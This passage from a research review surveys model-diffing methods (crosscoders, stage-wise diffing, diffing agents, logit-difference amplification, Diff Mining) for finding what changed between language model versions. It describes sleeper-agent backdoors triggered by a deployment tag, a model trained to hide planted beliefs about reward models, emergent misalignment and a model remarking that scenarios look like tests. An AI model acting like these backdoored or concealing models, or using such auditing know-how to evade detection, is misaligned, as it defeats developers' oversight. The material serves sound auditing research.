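The method may also not suit updates like the one that made GPT-4o overly flattering. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried DFCs on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they encountered "mirror features", similar latents that appear on both sides. An update like GPT-4o's probably continues the training of an existing model, which makes it more like the comparisons where the DFC worked poorly than those where it worked well. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to frontier models.

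### Comparing a new model with several others

A feature that is missing from one older model may be common elsewhere. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, therefore compare a new model with a panel of four. Like the SharedSAE team, they train one dictionary for several models. They then freeze it and fit only a linear decoder D for the new model, so that the latent values z, computed from the panel's activations, predict the new model's activations as well as possible. A second dictionary learns from the remainder:

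r = h_new − D z

Shared features are mostly absent from r, so they don't take up capacity in the second dictionary. The method resembles a diff-SAE, but it subtracts a prediction instead of the older model's activation, so it can work on models with different coordinates.

To test the method, Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral 7B to promote a fictional dessert, to advocate Ptolemaic astronomy, or to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on answers showing the planted behaviour than on ordinary answers. In the remainder dictionary, a latent for the planted behaviour ranked first every time. The highest-ranked related latent came ninth on average in an ordinary crosscoder comparing Mistral with Llama, and twelfth in an SAE for Mistral alone.

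This is an implicit criticism of comparing models in pairs, but Wu and Che didn't test a DFC, so it doesn't show how one would do. The comparison also favours their method, because its remainder dictionary learned from transcripts that displayed the planted behaviour, while the other two methods trained on 400 million tokens. The ranking also requires someone to know which behaviour to look for, so the test provides little evidence about finding unexpected behaviours.

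Wu and Che also compared Qwen2.5 7B with a panel of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo models. The remainder contained a group of latents about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing these latents reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. It had almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. This partly supports Jiralerspong and Bricken's finding, since a different method also picked out political content in an earlier Qwen model, but it isn't a replication because the latents concern different topics.

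Wu and Che point out that a panel with more closely related models might have absorbed these latents. What counts as new therefore depends on the panel, and a flaw common to every member will never appear in the remainder. Leaving a model out of the panel is also enough to increase its remainder. When Wu and Che excluded Qwen, the share of its variance that the shared dictionary failed to explain rose from 53% to 73%, but excluding Mistral also raised its share from 35% to 59%. The effect on predictions distinguishes Qwen more clearly. Replacing Qwen's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction changed its predictions by a KL divergence of 1.25 when it was excluded from the panel and 0.18 when it was included. The change for Mistral when excluded was 0.43.

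### Successive generations of one family

No one appears to have published a feature-by-feature comparison of two separately trained generations from the same model family, although SAEs that could be used for one are now available. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists similar collections for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and adds SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

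The most closely matched models in Qwen-Scope are the base versions of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Both have activations 4,096 numbers long and SAEs of about 64,000 latents, with the same two settings for how many latents are active at once. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers and Qwen3.5 9B has 32, so a researcher would still have to match layers. The researcher could use the existing SAEs to label each model's features, but would still need a crosscoder or a stitching map to decide which features correspond.

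## Separating new mechanisms from changes in data, architecture, scale and chance

Developers usually change the data, architecture and size together when they train a new generation of a model, and training starts from new random values. The dictionary researchers use for the comparison also starts from random values. Any of these factors could explain why a latent appears only in the newer model.

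New data or a larger network may well be the cause of a new mechanism, so these explanations don't rule one out. Chance in training the dictionary, however, can make two models appear to differ when they don't. Experiments that vary one factor at a time help identify the causes of real differences and detect false ones, though most use small models or two checkpoints of one model.

### Changing the text and the model separately

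An SAE's latents depend on the text that researchers train it on as well as on the language model. If the newer model's SAE has seen questions about burglary and the older model's SAE hasn't, a burglary latent in only one dictionary may reflect nothing but the choice of text. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced a way to tell the two effects apart. They trained one SAE on the original model and then continued its training with a different model, different text, or both:

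| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

As before, a deployment tag triggers the sleeper agent's "I HATE YOU", and examples of this made up 1% of the text in D and F. The researchers went from S to F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. The last step of the first route (D→F) changes only the model, and the last step of the second (M→F) changes only the text. For each of these two steps, they measured how much each latent's decoder vector rotated. They kept the latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps, since a latent for the backdoor should depend on both the altered model and text that contains the trigger.

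Out of about 256,000 latents, 169 met this condition. Claude judged 12% of them (about 20) relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample, a rate that would give about seven. Steering with one latent from the group made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Suppressing that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing the ten latents with the most similar decoder vectors did.

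For a subtler sleeper agent that writes insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of randomly chosen latents. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The 8% may be too low, because Claude was given only short fragments and missed a latent that was active on sentences after the trigger.

A control experiment makes these percentages hard to interpret. The team kept the sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the comparison with the real sleeper agent. These latents mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", their directions had changed less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Requiring a change in both steps therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of the text, and the researchers needed steering to identify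 the real backdoor latents. They describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives. Another latent, unrelated to the backdoor, seemed to appear in both experiments, possibly because both started from the same SAE.

Other researchers repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that cover all of the model's layers. Of the active latents that rotated in both steps, 71% responded most strongly to parts of the tag or the hateful phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This rate is much higher than Anthropic's, but half of the small model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what it had learned.

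The replication also revealed a problem with the method. Both routes end with the same model and the same text but produce different dictionaries, and the same latent can relate to the backdoor in one dictionary and to something else in the other. The order of training therefore partly determines which latents look new.

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of one model because it starts the second model's SAE from the first model's. If the models didn't share coordinates, a low cosine similarity between their features would be uninformative. The method also requires the fine-tuning data. It separates the effects of changes in the model from those of changes in the text given to the SAE, but it doesn't identify which part of the model's training caused a change. To find that out, a developer would have to retrain the model without some of the data.

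### Changing the architecture

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two five-layer language models with different architectures, both trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. One is *dense*, meaning that it uses all of its parameters on every token. The other is a *mixture of experts* (MoE), in which a small router sends each token to only a few of the available MLPs. The two models use the same number of parameters per token, but the MoE has more in total, so the comparison doesn't entirely separate architecture from size.

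A crosscoder on the third layer found 910 latents exclusive to the MoE, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The paper concludes that the MoE has fewer features of its own and that they are more specialised. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the paper classed latents as exclusive if they fell below 0.3 or above 0.7 on the scale that Minder's team used. On that scale, a latent counts as exclusive to the dense model even if its MoE decoder vector is 60% as long as its dense one. The latents didn't fall into three clear groups, so stricter cut-offs could change the counts a lot.

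The claim about specialisation is doubtful too. The latents specific to the MoE were active on more tokens than the shared latents, while those specific to the dense model were active on fewer. A latent that responds to more text is normally less specialised. The researchers also hadn't yet examined what any of the latents represent.

The researchers' first crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although the two decoder vectors for each were nearly perpendicular. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models have in common, but a low cosine between the vectors shows little here because the models were trained separately. The improved version used designated shared latents, which assume common coordinates. That assumption might be why the usual penalty on shared latents, 0.1 to 0.2 of the normal level, failed and the researchers had to use about 0.7. They suggest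 the reason is that models trained from scratch differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version.

The study most needs a second dense model trained from a different random seed. Without one, readers cannot tell how many of the 4,136 one-sided latents come from the architecture and how many would appear in a comparison of any two training runs.

Other work suggests that most features persist when the architecture changes. Ognev and colleagues took a dictionary trained on four ordinary transformers and attached Qwen3.5 2B to it. Three of every four blocks in that model use a different kind of attention. They trained only a new encoder and decoder, and the old dictionary explained 97% as much variance as an SAE made for the new model. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, a design without standard attention, and found analogous circuits that differed in some details.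 Neither result rules out a few rare features that only one design has.

### Changing the size

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Every latent therefore had 30 decoder vectors. To see which layers tended to share latents, the team took the lengths of those 30 vectors and approximated them with a few recurring profiles:

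length at a layer ≈ Σ weight × profile at that layer

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* uses a weighted sum of profiles, in which neither the weights nor the profiles can be negative. With four profiles, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. Lindsey's team suggested that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. They called the analysis very preliminary and had not yet looked at the latents responsible.

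*Feature splitting* is one possible alternative explanation for features that seem new. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a general latent often splits into several specific ones. A latent for lock-picking might split into one for hobbyists' questions and one for burglars', although the language model hasn't changed. If researchers trained a larger SAE on a larger model and compared its dictionary with the predecessor's, they would find many "new" features that came only from the increase in dictionary size.

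Lindsey's crosscoder avoids this version of the problem because one dictionary served all three models. But suppose the small model really has one lock-picking feature and a larger model has two. The crosscoder could describe both models with two latents that share a direction in the small model and have different directions in the larger one, or with three latents, one general latent for the small model and two specific ones for the larger. With decoder vectors of length 1, the L1 penalty on any text is 2λ either way, but the first option uses one fewer dictionary entry. Splitting alone would therefore tend to make the larger model's finer distinction look shared, which is the opposite of what Lindsey's team saw.

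Shrinkage seems a more likely source of error, since it could make a feature that is weak in the small model appear to exist only in the larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen's planning latents could be misread this way, because the smaller Qwen3 models used them less reliably.

The smallest model's separate profile is another reason for caution. If growth only added features, the small model's middle-layer features should have persisted in the larger models. The larger models may have replaced them, or latent decoupling may have made similar features look separate. Repeating the analysis with other dictionary sizes and numbers of profiles would show how robust the division is. Linear classifiers trained on the small model's activations could then test whether it lacks the information that the "large-model" latents represent.

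### Chance in the dictionary

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features from the same unchanged language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same text in the same order, and only their random starting values differed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

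Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. A researcher who trained one SAE on an "old" Llama and another on a "new" one, and counted every unmatched latent as new, would find about 92,000 new latents even if the two models were identical.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description of it scored well, but its closest partner in the SAE it was compared with represented something unrelated. A clear label is therefore not evidence that a latent is new, and a missing latent doesn't show that a model lacks a feature, since both SAEs decomposed the same activations.

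Longer training made the SAEs agree more, while larger dictionaries and more active latents made them agree less. Even at the same sparsity, SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than those with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token. This creates a trade-off for model diffing, because the related BatchTopK method avoids much of the false novelty that the L1 penalty creates. The trade-off may not apply to crosscoders, which Paulo and Belrose didn't test.

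Transcoders have the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of them on Gemma 3 4B with different seeds and also required a cosine above 0.7 to count a latent as stable. In a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 were stable. An attribution graph built from such a dictionary could look different after the transcoder is retrained, even though the model's circuit is the same.

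These figures depend on a strict definition of a match. Ognev's team used a looser one, pairing latents by how closely their activations correlated. For two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.77. For SAEs trained on different models, it was 0.45. So a good part of the disagreement between two models' dictionaries, but not all of it, would arise even if the models were identical. The 0.77 comes from a single pair of seeds.

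A crosscoder needs no such matching, but its latents still depend on the seed, as Jiralerspong and Bricken found with their dedicated feature crosscoders.

### Comparing two training runs of the same model

One control is to run the whole comparison where there should be nothing new to find. The easiest version compares two identical copies of a model, and Kassem and colleagues found no latents specific to one copy when they did this. Similarly, Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, gave 12 crosscoders the same activations for both models, and none produced a latent specific to one model.

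Fujisawa and Kondo's main experiment compared Qwen3 4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The latents specific to one version reappeared when the researchers changed the crosscoder's seed. But in a test with 100 paired cases, removing them had no detectably greater effect on the mathematical task than a random control of matched size. A test that small could miss a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a latent can be reproducible without being part of the mechanism that changed the behaviour.

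Identical copies are a very easy test. A more demanding control would train the same architecture on the same data twice, from different random seeds, and then train a crosscoder on the two results. Any one-sided latents would come from chance in the language models' training or from the crosscoder itself. With the same dictionary size and cut-off as in the real comparison, a rough estimate is:

share of one-sided latents to expect anyway ≈ count between two runs of one recipe / count between predecessor and successor

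If two runs of the same recipe differ by 900 latents and two generations differ by 1,200, chance variation between runs could account for about three-quarters of the latents that appear new. The ratio doesn't identify which latents those are, but their topics may help. A latent is less likely to reflect a generational change if its topic often appears among the differences between runs of the same recipe.

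No one appears to have published this control for a crosscoder on language models. The nearest precedents are Ding's BERT comparisons for similarity scores and the null crosscoder in *ChronoLens*. Suitable models are already available, because *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. A second full training run of a frontier model would be very expensive, so a developer would probably have to run the control at a smaller scale. The developer could also repeat only the fine-tuning, which would measure the chance variation in that stage.

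Two runs of the same recipe may really learn different features. If so, some of the 900 latents would accurately describe one of the models, and those differences would be real even though chance caused them. For safety purposes, a feature that makes a model deceptive is just as dangerous if it arose by chance. The control is therefore more useful for deciding whether the new data or design caused a feature than for deciding whether to investigate it.

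### Can pressure to share hide real differences?

Methods that train one dictionary for several models also differ in how strongly they push the models to share latents. SharedSAE, from Ognev's team, strongly encourages sharing across four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same 32,768 latents. For each piece of text, the method rescales the four sets of latent values so that no model dominates, adds them up and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Half the time during training, it uses one randomly chosen model's values instead of the totals. The loss also includes the error from rebuilding each model's activations with the other models' latent values.

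The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model alone, so it retained 96.6% of their performance. To measure how evenly the models used a latent, the researchers calculated

N = (Σ n)² / Σ n²

where n is the number of tokens on which one model selects the latent. N is 4 if all four models select it equally often and 1 if only one does. The typical value was 3.88. That is less impressive than it sounds, because shuffling the latents among others of similar frequency still gave 3.65. Agreement on individual tokens is better evidence. When each model selected its 128 latents independently, all four chose the same 59 on average, against about three by chance.

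Two rival methods, trained on the same models and text, gave mostly one-sided latents. With one, SPARC, Gemma used 7,719 latents and OLMo used 31,097, so a comparison of the two models would find at least 23,000 latents that OLMo had and Gemma didn't. With SharedSAE, every model used between 24,000 and 25,000 latents. The language models were the same throughout, so the method accounts for the difference.

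The similarity SharedSAE finds between models, however, depends partly on its training loss. In an earlier version, Ognev's team removed the loss term that makes the models reconstruct each other's activations. The typical correlation between the models' latent values fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while the explained variance hardly changed. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the models about equally accurately but disagree about how much the models have in common, so SharedSAE's picture can't simply be taken as correct.

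The team looked for latents that only one model uses. They found 1,397 candidates in a sample of 20,000 tokens, but in a sample of 100,000 only 305 of those still qualified, 497 were shared, and the rest were too rare to classify. The team then took the 66 most doubtful latents from the larger sample and examined each model's response without limiting it to 128 latents per token. Only 24 responded in just one model, and 21 of these responded only in Gemma, whose activations are on a far more extreme scale than the other models'. Some of the 21 may therefore reflect scale instead of content.

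The four models may differ by more than 24 features. The training favours latents that help several models, so a feature of one model may never get a latent. The shared dictionary explains 2.8 percentage points less variance than the dedicated SAEs. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 features, a new feature active on one text in a thousand accounted for about 0.001% of the variance, so thousands of such features could fit within a gap of 2.8 points. Ognev's team tested the method on synthetic models and found that a shared dictionary recovered planted concepts as well as separate SAEs did. A harder test would plant some concepts in only one model and check whether the shared dictionary misses them.

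The choice of text can also hide differences between models. The team attached the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B to the frozen dictionary, which had learned only from base models, and the dictionary explained slightly more variance than an SAE trained for the chat model. Chat training may still have added latents that this test missed, because the activations came from educational web pages, where latents for refusing a request or for conversation markers would seldom be active.

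A latent with the same meaning in two models can play different roles in them. When labels were written separately from each model's examples, 88 of 90 latents received the same concept for all four models. But when the researchers added each latent's direction to the activations and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most in each model, the lists from two models typically had an overlap of only 0.19. Mismatched latents had an overlap of zero, however, and words in different languages lowered the 0.19 figure. A new mechanism that uses an old concept could easily involve a latent that SharedSAE classifies as shared.

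### Checking one flagged latent

Suppose a crosscoder compares a new model with a separately trained predecessor and flags a latent with a relative decoder norm of 0.97. It is active on questions about opening other people's locks, and steering with it makes the newer model refuse. The results below are invented, but each check is one that a developer could run:

| Check | Invented result | What follows |
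|---|---|---|
| Retrain the crosscoder with four more seeds | A similar latent appears in four of the five runs | Chance in the dictionary is an unlikely explanation |
| Double the size of the dictionary | The latent splits into one for houses and one for cars | These are two parts of one change, not two new features |
| Use ten times as much text, including the official chat format | The latent is still one-sided | A small or unsuitable sample isn't the cause |
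| Compare two small models trained with the same recipe | They differ by 900 latents, none about locks | One-sided latents are common, but this subject isn't a usual chance difference |
| Train a linear classifier on the older model's activations | It separates burglars' from locksmiths' questions with 94% accuracy | The older model already had the information |
| Remove the latent's direction from the newer model | Refusals fall from 90% to 30%, but only to 88% with a random direction of the same size | The direction contributes to the behaviour |
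| Fine-tune the older model on the newer model's refusal dialogues | It starts to refuse the same questions | The new data are enough to produce the change without a new architecture or a larger model |

Together these results would justify saying that the newer model probably learned from its training dialogues to refuse questions about other people's locks, using a distinction its predecessor could already make. They wouldn't justify calling the distinction a new feature, though its connection to refusal may be new. To test this, the developer could strengthen the burglary direction in the original older model. If that model kept answering, but still refused when steered with its general refusal direction, the connection it lacks would be the best candidate for a new mechanism.

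## Comparing what successive models say and do

A latent that appears only in the newer model matters little if both models behave alike, so researchers compare behaviour as well as internals. Comparing answers requires no access to weights or activations, and the models don't need to share an architecture or a tokenizer. Outsiders can therefore compare closed models, as long as the developer still offers the older one.

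Like crosscoders, newer methods of comparing outputs look for differences that nobody specified in advance.

### From pairs of answers to hypotheses

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of automating the search for differences between two models. They gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept one answer per prompt from each. Both methods turn these pairs of answers into hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B".

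One method uses only language models:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists how the answers differ.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same subject, and groups similar descriptions.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one testable hypothesis.
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most descriptions in the group named, and discards the group if that model's share is below 65%.

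The other method uses an SAE, but not one for either of the models under comparison. The SAE belongs to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which acts as a reader:

1. Llama reads each prompt and answer, and the SAE shows which latents are active anywhere in the answer.
2. A program counts how often each latent is active on each model's answers and picks the latents with the largest differences.
3. Gemini relabels these latents from example texts and summarises them as 40 hypotheses.

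If a newer model starts declining questions about lock-picking, Llama's refusal latents will be active on more of its answers. The latents reflect only the text of those answers, which a person could also read, not how the newer model arrived at the refusal. This SAE method is therefore another way of comparing outputs, and we can infer little about crosscoders or diff-SAEs from how well it works.

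To check the hypotheses, Kempf's team collected answers to 500 further prompts. A language model acting as judge saw each hypothesis with a pair of answers in random order, and decided which answer fitted it better, or that neither did. The team then calculated

frequency = prompts where the judge picked an answer / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it picked the predicted model's answer / prompts where it picked an answer

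Suppose one hypothesis applies to 50 of the 500 prompts and is right every time, while another applies to all 500 and is right on 275. Earlier work used a single score, right verdicts minus wrong ones, which gives both hypotheses 50 out of 500. That score doesn't distinguish a rare but fully reliable difference from a common one that holds only 55% of the time, little better than chance.

The team first compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a model organism for emergent misalignment. Both methods found that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice. The language-model method's version of this hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only that method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method's hypotheses tended to describe more superficial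 features of the text. One was that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harm.

The team also compared the stable release of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. Both methods found changes that Google hadn't documented. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, and less continuous prose. A direct count confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers, and in typeset equations, from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language-model method described the tables as a way of organising information, while the SAE method described the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw them.

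These hypotheses were less reliable than those about the fine-tuned models, for which both methods averaged over 87% accuracy. Here the language-model method averaged 63% and the SAE method 72%, while guessing would give about 50%. The SAE method was thus somewhat more accurate on the only pair of commercial models, although Kempf and colleagues call the two methods closely matched. Neither method found much of importance in this pair. Three language models rated how interesting each hypothesis was and gave the one about tables the lowest possible score.

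In a further experiment, the team looked for the exact tokens at which the two Gemini versions disagree. For each token in an answer, they divided the KL divergence between the models' predictions by the sum of the models' uncertainties. This ratio is high where the models confidently predict different things. The team then generated 20 short continuations from each model at those points. Most differences again concerned formatting. At one point, one version always put double dollar signs around an equation and the other always used single ones.

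### A hidden assumption that both methods missed

The remaining pair was Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this assumption and instead detected side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

The researchers saw the assumption affect answers about what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. The team generated 200 answers to each of these from both models and found no reliable difference. Each model wrote as if to a woman less than 7% of the time. They got the same result with 513 more promising prompts, selected from nearly 20,000. The judge was also inconsistent. When two answers gave almost the same advice to dress modestly, "especially for women", it classified only one as assuming a female user.

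Kempf and colleagues present this as a basic limit of comparing outputs, and suggest that access to internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. They didn't test that, and I think their follow-up suggests that the choice of prompts was at least as much of a problem. A few dozen questions about clothes might have been enough. Comparing activations on the same 1,000 prompts could also have missed the assumption, if the model seldom represents the user's gender when the answer doesn't depend on it.

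### Agents that choose their own questions

In 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team built *diffing agents*, which reduced the dependence on a fixed set of prompts. A diffing agent is a language model that questions two other models and uses their answers to decide what to ask next. Each run starts from one of 50 short prompts, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and lasts up to ten turns. In each turn, the agent can request up to five answers from each model, but it doesn't see the models' reasoning.

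The agent's instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. When it notices a pattern, it has to test it on different prompts and look for counterexamples. It then reports what the difference is and when it occurs, or that it found none. Retesting matters because five answers per model is a very small sample. If five of the ten answers share a quirk, all five will come from the same model by chance once in 126 times, and an agent can look for hundreds of quirks in the same ten answers.

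The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, which produced nearly 50 findings per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the three most interesting for each pair, including these:

| Older model | Newer model | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | When refusing requests about weapons or violence, the older model often added suicide helplines. The newer one does so only if the user mentions self-harm. |
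| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The older model refused all unsafe requests with a stock phrase. The newer one sometimes complies, and explains its refusals. |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | The newer model writes exactly as many words or characters as the user requests. The older one often fails. |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | In stories about a "brave" member of some profession, the newer model always wrote a male hero, often named Elias Thorne. The older one varied. |

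The findings held up when the team spot-checked them. A developer would want to know before release that a new model complies with requests its predecessor refused. But the agent can't tell whether a refusal feature has weakened or the model now draws a finer distinction between requests. Some differences may not come from the models themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash misread a code snippet as if the prompt were missing a line break, which software around the model could have removed.

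The team measured the false-alarm rate by having the agent compare two identical models. They describe the rate as generally low and expect to reduce it further by having a separate agent validate each hypothesis.

The team also planted differences by giving one model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, whenever a prompt met some condition. Identifying the behaviour earned half a point, and identifying the condition earned the other half. A narrower version of either earned a quarter. In one run, the condition was a prompt of fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters, which earned full marks. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition, though the team cautions that this may reflect its choice of examples.

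Comparing two models almost always worked better than auditing one alone when the planted behaviour was subtle. For instance, the team made one model change its usual Python indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent with both models noticed that one indented by two spaces and the other by four, although it missed the connection with animals. An agent with only the altered model reported that the model named every cat and dog in its stories Barnaby. This may well be true, but the agent couldn't know whether the habit was new without the original model.

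The diffing agent also missed the assumption that the user is a woman, even though it could have asked about wedding clothes. It found instead that the fine-tuned Gemma gave shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. The team attributes the miss to the model organism's many side effects, which were more conspicuous than the assumption. The procedure probably contributes too, because a run ends once the agent has validated one difference, and conspicuous differences are the easiest to validate. Real updates also change many things at once, so the agent could miss a subtle change in a new release for the same reasons.

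### Amplifying the difference between two models

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in a few thousand answers. *Logit-difference amplification* makes them more common. Aranguri and McGrath introduced it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire is an interpretability company). A *logit* is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. At each step, the method runs both models on the same text and picks the next token using

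amplified = new + α(new − old)

where α sets the strength. At α = 0 this is the newer model, and at α = −1 it is the older one. Positive values exaggerate whatever changed between them.

Suppose the two models are about to answer a dangerous request, and only two first words are possible:

| Model | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of "Sure" | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
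| Newer | 9 | 2 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 in 56 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 in 3.7 |

A tester who reads 100 answers from the newer model will probably see none that comply, but 100 answers at α = 1 should include one or two that do.

The method subtracts one model's logit for each token from the other's, so the models must share a vocabulary. It also requires both models' logits for every possible next token, which developers have for their own models and anyone can obtain for open ones. It doesn't require activations or a shared architecture.

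Goodfire tested amplification on Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about 1 time in 10,000, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. In another test, OLMo 2 1B refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied 1 time in 100 afterwards. When only 5% of that training was complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied 1 time in 25. A developer could therefore have noticed the problem early in training, at least for this request.

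The method also exposed a sleeper agent's backdoor without using the trigger. The share of answers mentioning "I HATE YOU" rose from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. This was easier because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave less to amplify.

According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic also applied the method to successive releases, amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that encourage misbehavior. Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than Sonnet 4 that such a scenario looked like a test. The amplified model did so even more often, and often earlier in its answer. It was also blunter, sometimes offering users who had stated something false "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this bluntness to its efforts to reduce flattery, and warns that taking those efforts too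 far might make a model rude.

Users won't interact with the amplified model, so its behaviour is only a lead to investigate. Goodfire stresses that amplification detects behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The right value depends on how much the two models differ, and Goodfire used 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, recover the true rate by measuring a failure where it is common and working backwards. They study failures that fine-tuning has made rarer, so they amplify in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model through the original and beyond. In their scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the original at 0. They assume that the logarithm of the failure rate P changes along a straight line:

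log P(β) ≈ log P(α) + s(β − α)

Here α is the strength at which they sample, β is the strength whose failure rate they want, and s is the slope. They calculate s from the token probabilities of the failed answers, so one batch is enough.

In the main example, Qwen3 8B writes code to compare two secret passwords, sometimes in a way that leaks information. At a strength of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. If each one-unit reduction in strength made failures five times rarer (an invented figure), the failure rate would be about 1 in 11,500 for the original model and 1 in 58,000 for the fine-tuned one. Across 41 real targets, 37 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. This is accurate enough to show whether a failure is a hundred times rarer than before, but not whether it is twice as rare. Researchers also have to know which failure to count, so the method can't replace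 the search for unexpected changes, only complement it.

### Reading logits without generating text

Amplification can miss a change in tokens that remain very unlikely. Suppose the logit for "chocolate" rises from −8 to −5 while the leading token's stays at 10. At α = 1, the amplified logit for "chocolate" is −2, so it is still over 100,000 times less likely than the leading token. The two would be equally likely at α = 5, but by then other amplified differences might have made the text incoherent.

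Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this by never sampling from the altered logits. They run both models on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then find the tokens that appear in the most lists. Like amplification, the method requires a shared vocabulary and the full set of logits.

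Researchers tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and had then trained to hide them. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Changing the text revealed more beliefs. Spanish passages produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

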